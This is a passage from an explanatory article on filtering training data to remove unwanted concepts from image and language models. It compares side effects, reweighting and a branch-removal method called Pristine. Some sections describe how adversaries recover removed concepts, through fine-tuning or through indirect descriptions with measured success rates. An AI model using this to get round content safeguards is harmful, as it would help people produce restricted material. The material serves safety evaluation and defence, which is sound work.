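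The effect of filtering lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from the removed subject. Models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't bring back any of the knowledge, whereas in the Friedrich experiment, further training on ordinary attractive pictures had undone much of the benefit of filtering.

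O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the effect of filtering depends on the kind of content. A scientific fact is precise and appears in only a small part of the training data, so a model trained without it can't easily infer it. Toxicity is a general tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, the resulting models weren't consistently harder to misuse, and were sometimes easier.

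This is similar to the difference between Sprigatito, a specific character that prompting couldn't recover, and violence, a broad category that the model could still produce after every flagged example was removed. But the similarity doesn't extend to deliberate further training, which restored Sprigatito and largely failed to restore the biology. One likely reason is that there was less to learn about Sprigatito, which is a single visual design, than about the biology, where the tests had around a thousand questions and many depended on separate facts. Removing one concept from an image generator may be more like removing one fact from a language model than like removing a whole field.

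The language result also has limits. The models were small, the tests were multiple-choice questions or variants of them, and the filtered models could still use the missing information if the prompt contained it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, since anyone able to train a model for a hundred steps could probably continue for thousands. They expect finding enough good text on the removed subject to be harder.

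## What does filtering cost in quality and coverage?

The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues used did little harm to their language models' other abilities, but an image filter is harder to limit to its target. A photograph of a child may also show a playground, a dog and a parent, so a developer who deletes it also loses a training example of each.

Creţu and colleagues used a child filter that removed about 27% of the images in each of their two collections, and most of the removed images showed no child. The researchers then tested what else the models trained on the filtered data had lost.

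### Playgrounds and mothers

The test used three one-word prompts naming subjects that often appear with children: "playground", "mother" and "woman". Each model generated 50 images per prompt, with the same starting noise for every model. At least three people rated each image on a scale from −3 to 3.

Filtering degraded images of playgrounds the most. On LAION-Face, it lowered raters' confidence that an image showed a playground by 2.28 points, about as much as the 2.06-point drop for the filter's target, a child wearing glasses. On CC3M, the drop for playgrounds was only 0.35 points, which could be due to chance.

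The likely reason is that every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children. Removing pictures of children therefore removed most pictures of playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

The filtered models could still generate mothers, and on CC3M raters recognised them more easily than before filtering. Creţu and colleagues suggest this is because a picture of a mother without a child is simpler to learn from. But the mothers looked older, by 12.5 years on CC3M and 8.8 years on LAION-Face. On LAION-Face they were also more likely to look like paintings or dolls. Based on the published odds, the share of such images rose from about 22% to 50% for "mother", and from about 30% to 48% for "woman". The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings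 but didn't measure this.

The other results for "woman" were reassuring. With filtering, the women looked about 6 years younger on CC3M and 3 years older on LAION-Face, and both changes could be due to chance. These estimates don't support the claim in Creţu and colleagues' introduction that filtering makes it harder to get young women from this prompt.

A larger collection would solve only part of the problem. With billions of images, enough pictures of playgrounds should survive the filter for a model to learn what one looks like. But size doesn't affect the change in mothers' ages, which happens because the filter removes a larger share of the pictures of younger mothers. Suppose half the pictures of mothers show women under 40, and the filter removes 80% of those because they usually include a small child. If it removes only 40% of the pictures of older mothers, younger mothers fall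 from half to a quarter of the pictures of mothers that remain.

### A filter with fewer false positives

Some of these losses might have occurred because the filter removed harmless images by mistake. To check, Creţu and colleagues trained another model on each collection after applying a more selective filter, which detected slightly fewer children but wrongly removed far fewer images.

| Side effect | Original filter | More selective filter |
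|---|---|---|
| LAION-Face: confidence in "playground" | −2.28 points | −1.78 points |
| LAION-Face: age of "mother" | +8.8 years | +2.9 years (within chance) |
| LAION-Face: odds that "woman" looks like art or a doll | 2.2 times | 0.6 times (within chance) |
| CC3M: confidence in "playground" | −0.35 points (within chance) | −0.92 points |
| CC3M: age of "mother" | +12.5 years | +13.6 years |
| CC3M: odds that "mother" looks like art or a doll | 2.4 times (within chance) | 3.6 times |

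According to the paper, the selective filter fixed two side effects on LAION-Face and created two new ones on CC3M. The second effect on CC3M probably isn't new, because the original filter had raised the same odds by a factor of 2.4, an increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

It is harder to explain why the model got worse at drawing playgrounds on CC3M, since a filter that removes fewer images should leave at least as many playgrounds. Chance differences between training runs may explain this, because there was only one model per filter and collection. The effects that appeared with both filters are more convincing. The results for playgrounds on LAION-Face and the age of mothers on CC3M changed by similar amounts however many harmless images the filter removed, so these effects seem to come from removing the images of children.

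### Why overall scores barely moved

Developers usually judge image quality with a single score computed over thousands of images. Creţu and colleagues used CMMD, which measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real images with the same captions, so a lower score is better. They took the captions from CC3M and from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and also scored the images with faces separately.

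| Test images | CC3M model, unfiltered | CC3M model, filtered | LAION-Face model, unfiltered | LAION-Face model, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.572 | 1.587 | 1.474 | 1.488 |
| COCO, faces only | 1.809 | 1.859 | 1.636 | 1.631 |
| CC3M | 1.183 | 1.221 | 1.199 | 1.190 |
| CC3M, faces only | 1.395 | 1.466 | 1.210 | 1.206 |

Only two of the eight changes were statistically significant, both for the CC3M model on CC3M's own test images, and the larger was about 5%. Even these may not be real losses, because if the test images show children as often as the rest of CC3M does, a model that draws fewer children, as the developer intended, will match the test images less closely.

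The LAION-Face scores hardly changed, although that model had lost most of its ability to draw playgrounds. If 25 of 5,000 captions mention a playground and the model gets them all wrong, 99.5% of the images are unaffected. CMMD also compares the two sets of images as a whole, without checking each image against its caption, so a convincing picture of an empty park in place of a playground barely affects the score.

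Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering out unsafe training images did not measurably worsen their models' results on three scores. They generated 30,000 images from COCO captions with each model. The first score, FID, measures how far the generated images are from real photographs, so lower is better. The second measures how well images match their captions, and the third predicts which images people would prefer.

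| Training data | FID | Match with caption | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million images, 1.2% unsafe | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.19 |
| The same without the unsafe images | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.23 |
| 100,000 images, 1.2% unsafe | 26.5 | 0.256 | −1.21 |

The first two rows are nearly identical. But in the third row, cutting the training set by 99% made the images much less varied, yet FID improved slightly and the other two scores barely moved. These scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing 1% of the data.

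The finding is still plausible, because removing 1.2% of the images leaves nearly everything else in place. The child filter removed over 20 times as large a share, and children appear in many everyday scenes. How quality is measured probably matters even more than how many images are removed, since the child filter also seemed to do almost no harm until people rated single subjects. Friedrich and colleagues didn't test single subjects, and they report no quality scores for their stricter filter, which removed another 14.7% of the images. Their result therefore supports light filtering of unsafe images, but it doesn't show that heavier filtering preserves quality.

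### The balance of men and women

Filtering out a small share of the data can also have side effects if it removes some kinds of images more than others. OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 removed only about 5% of the data. When OpenAI gave its two GLIDE test models the prompt "a ceo", the one trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than of women, and the one trained on filtered data produced almost only images of men.

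OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI measured the effect on the whole dataset by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent, while "man" became only 6% less frequent.

That gap seems too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to just under 48%. The filter may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture, such as women in office clothes, or the prompt may have been an extreme example.

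OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection is half cat images and half dog images, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then outnumber dogs two to one, so counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image in the filtered set then received the weight

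weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one that remains after filtering counts four times.

OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a very powerful one could learn the filter's exact rule and separate the deleted images from the kept ones. It would then give all the kept images the same weight, which would correct nothing. A weaker classifier only detects that broad kinds of image have become rarer.

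After reweighting, "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI also trained its filtered model further on the reweighted data. The model's results on the biased examples found earlier then came much closer to the unfiltered model's. OpenAI acknowledged that counting words is only a rough measure of bias.

Reweighting would be riskier after a child filter. Such a filter reduces the share of child images the most, so the classifier would give the highest weights to the child images that the filter missed. On CC3M, where that share fell by a factor of about 12, full reweighting could give each missed image a weight close to 12 and undo much of the filter's effect. To avoid this, a developer would have to exclude child images from the reweighting and restore only related subjects, such as playgrounds and mothers.

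The other remedy is to filter less, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3 and Stability AI for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stability AI said its dataset for version 2 had greatly improved pictures of buildings, wildlife and landscapes, so an overall score could have risen while pictures of people got worse.

### Keeping the images and removing a branch

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, propose a way to avoid this trade-off. They train on all the images, because unwanted images also contain useful information about things like light, shadow and materials. But they try to store what the model learns about the unwanted concept in a separate part of the network, which the developer removes before anyone uses the model.

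The separation takes place in the attention layers, the parts of the network that connect words in the prompt with areas of the image. In a Pristine model, each of these layers has three parallel branches with their own parameters. One is for wanted concepts, one is for unwanted concepts, and one is shared. Training works as follows:

1. A language model splits each caption in two. If teapots are unwanted, "a bronze teapot on a wooden table" becomes "a teapot" and "an object made of bronze on a wooden table".
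2. The text encoder processes the two parts separately, so the word "teapot" never reaches the shared branch.
3. The shared branch receives the description of the scene. The name of the object goes to the wanted or the unwanted branch, depending on the object.
4. The network adds the contributions of both active branches to its working version of the image, x:

x ← x + Δx_shared + Δx_named

Here Δx_shared is the change from the shared branch and Δx_named is the change from whichever branch received the name. The training objective is otherwise standard. After training, the developer deletes the unwanted branch. The shared branch may still hold what the model learned about bronze from pictures of teapots, and can apply it to other objects.

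In a small experiment with handwritten digits, researchers treated 0 to 4 as wanted and 5 to 9 as unwanted. In the training data, the wanted digits were all thin, while the unwanted ones were some thin and some thick. The digit's name went to the wanted or unwanted branch, and its thickness went to the shared branch. With the unwanted branch removed, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, but it did not draw 5 to 9.

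### Results on ImageNet

The main test used ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 labelled classes. The researchers kept 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, and treated the other 869 as unwanted. They trained one kind of model on all the images, a second on the wanted classes only, and a third called Pristine. The second kind is the result of ordinary data filtering, except that labels instead of a detector identify the unwanted images.

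They did this with two network designs, Stable Diffusion's and a newer one called MMJiT. To test for unwanted classes, they requested each class by name against a plain background ten times and had an image classifier identify each result. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well pictures of wanted classes match their full captions.

| Model | Wanted classes drawn correctly | Unwanted classes drawn | FID, wanted classes | Match with caption |
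|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion design, all images | 82% | 67% | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion design, wanted only | 80% | 2% | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion design, Pristine | 81% | 0% | 8.35 | 0.63 |
| MMJiT, all images | 83% | 56% | 6.68 | 0.79 |
| MMJiT, wanted only | 79% | 0% | 8.23 | 0.63 |
| MMJiT, Pristine | 91% | 0% | 7.32 | 0.75 |

Ordinary filtering suppressed the unwanted classes very well. For the Stable Diffusion design, it raised Q from 3 to about 150, whereas the child filter raised Q only from about 2 to 12.

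However, filtering was easier here because people had labelled the images. Far fewer unwanted examples should therefore have remained, although some unwanted objects may still appear in the background of dog pictures. A model trained on little except dog pictures has also learned few parts that it could combine into a garbage truck. The test was also strict, since an image counted only if the classifier picked the exact class out of 1,000.

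To see whether the dogs were a special case, the researchers repeated the test with 150 randomly chosen classes as the wanted ones. Models trained on the filtered data generated images of unwanted classes 1% and 4% of the time, compared with 53% and 66% for the models trained on everything. So filtering still worked when the remaining images were much more varied.

But in the dog test, the filter removed about 87% of the classes, and this time even the overall scores fell clearly. The losses were larger in the random split. With MMJiT, the filtered model drew only 25% of the wanted classes correctly, compared with 57% for the model trained on everything.

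The Pristine models recovered most of the lost quality in the dog test. They have more parameters than the filtered models, but enlarging a filtered model to a similar size didn't improve it, so the gain must come from the extra images. The advantage was less consistent with the random split. The MMJiT version drew 39% of wanted classes correctly, still far below 57%, and the Stable Diffusion version drew 54%, about the same as ordinary filtering.

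Two further tests support the researchers' account of how the method works. In the first, they switched the unwanted branch back on in place of the wanted one, and the models drew unwanted classes 42% and 62% of the time and almost no wanted ones. In the second, they asked for dogs made of materials that were common only in the unwanted classes, such as bronze and moss. The Pristine model closed about 63% of the gap in similarity to reference images between the filtered model and the one trained on everything.

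The researchers also compared Pristine with four methods for suppressing concepts in a model that has already learned them. The method with the best balance still drew unwanted classes 7% of the time, and its score for matching captions fell to 0.31, below even the filtered model's 0.48. When a developer knows in advance what to exclude, both filtering and Pristine seem better than removing it afterwards.

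### Indirect descriptions and web images

An adversary can describe an unwanted concept without naming it, so Sundara Rajan and colleagues wrote 15 descriptions of each class that left out its name, such as a small red beetle with black spots for a ladybird. With the Stable Diffusion design, the Pristine model generated the unwanted class 2.82% of the time, the filtered model 2.80%, and the model trained on all the data 32.3%. With MMJiT, the rates were 6.2% for the Pristine model and 40.2% for the model trained on all the data.

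For the Pristine models, describing a class worked better than naming it, which almost never succeeded. This makes sense because filtering removed the name along with the class, while the colours and shapes also appear in the data that was kept. At a success rate of 6.2%, an adversary would need 47 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer who tested only names would greatly overestimate the protection. The researchers wrote all the descriptions in advance, so an adversary who revised them in response to the images might do better.

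The last test was closer to commercial practice and used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. Of the 11 unwanted categories, six were sensitive, including children, weapons and copyrighted characters, and five were ordinary, such as dogs and denim. An AI model labelled about 38% of the images as containing at least one unwanted category. Because web images rarely have one main subject, the researchers used a simpler Pristine model with only a shared branch and an unwanted branch.

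| Model | Unwanted category drawn on request | Q | First quality test | Second quality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.4% | 4 | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Filtered | 5.9% | 50 | 79.3 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.3% | 22 | 82.3 | 5.02 |

Both quality tests measure how well a model follows prompts for wanted subjects, and higher scores are better. Pristine recovered about 61% of the quality lost to filtering on the first test, but only 29% on the second. It also produced unwanted categories more than twice as often as the filtered model. Developers using web data therefore still have to choose between quality and protection, and ordinary filtering is the better choice for those who care mainly about protection.

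The values of Q are averages over all 11 categories, so they don't show how hard it was to elicit images from any particular category. The judge was also an AI model, told to reject images that looked malformed or unconvincing, so a less demanding adversary would need fewer queries. Because the judge came from the same family of models as the labeller, it may have missed the same kinds of image in the output that the labeller missed in the training data.

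Pristine still needs a good detector. If the labeller misses an unwanted image in CC12M, the whole caption goes to the shared branch, which the developer keeps. The method reduces the pressure on the shared parts of the network to learn what an unwanted object looks like, but even with perfect labels, the training objective doesn't penalise them for learning it.

It may also be a poor choice for open-weight models. The parameters that remain were trained alongside the unwanted images, so a little further training might bring the concept back more easily than in a filtered model. The researchers did not test this, since they only tried prompts on the finished models. They present the method as an addition to later safeguards, for concepts that a developer can list before training. It can't replace filtering for images that are illegal to possess, because the developer would have to keep and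 train on them.
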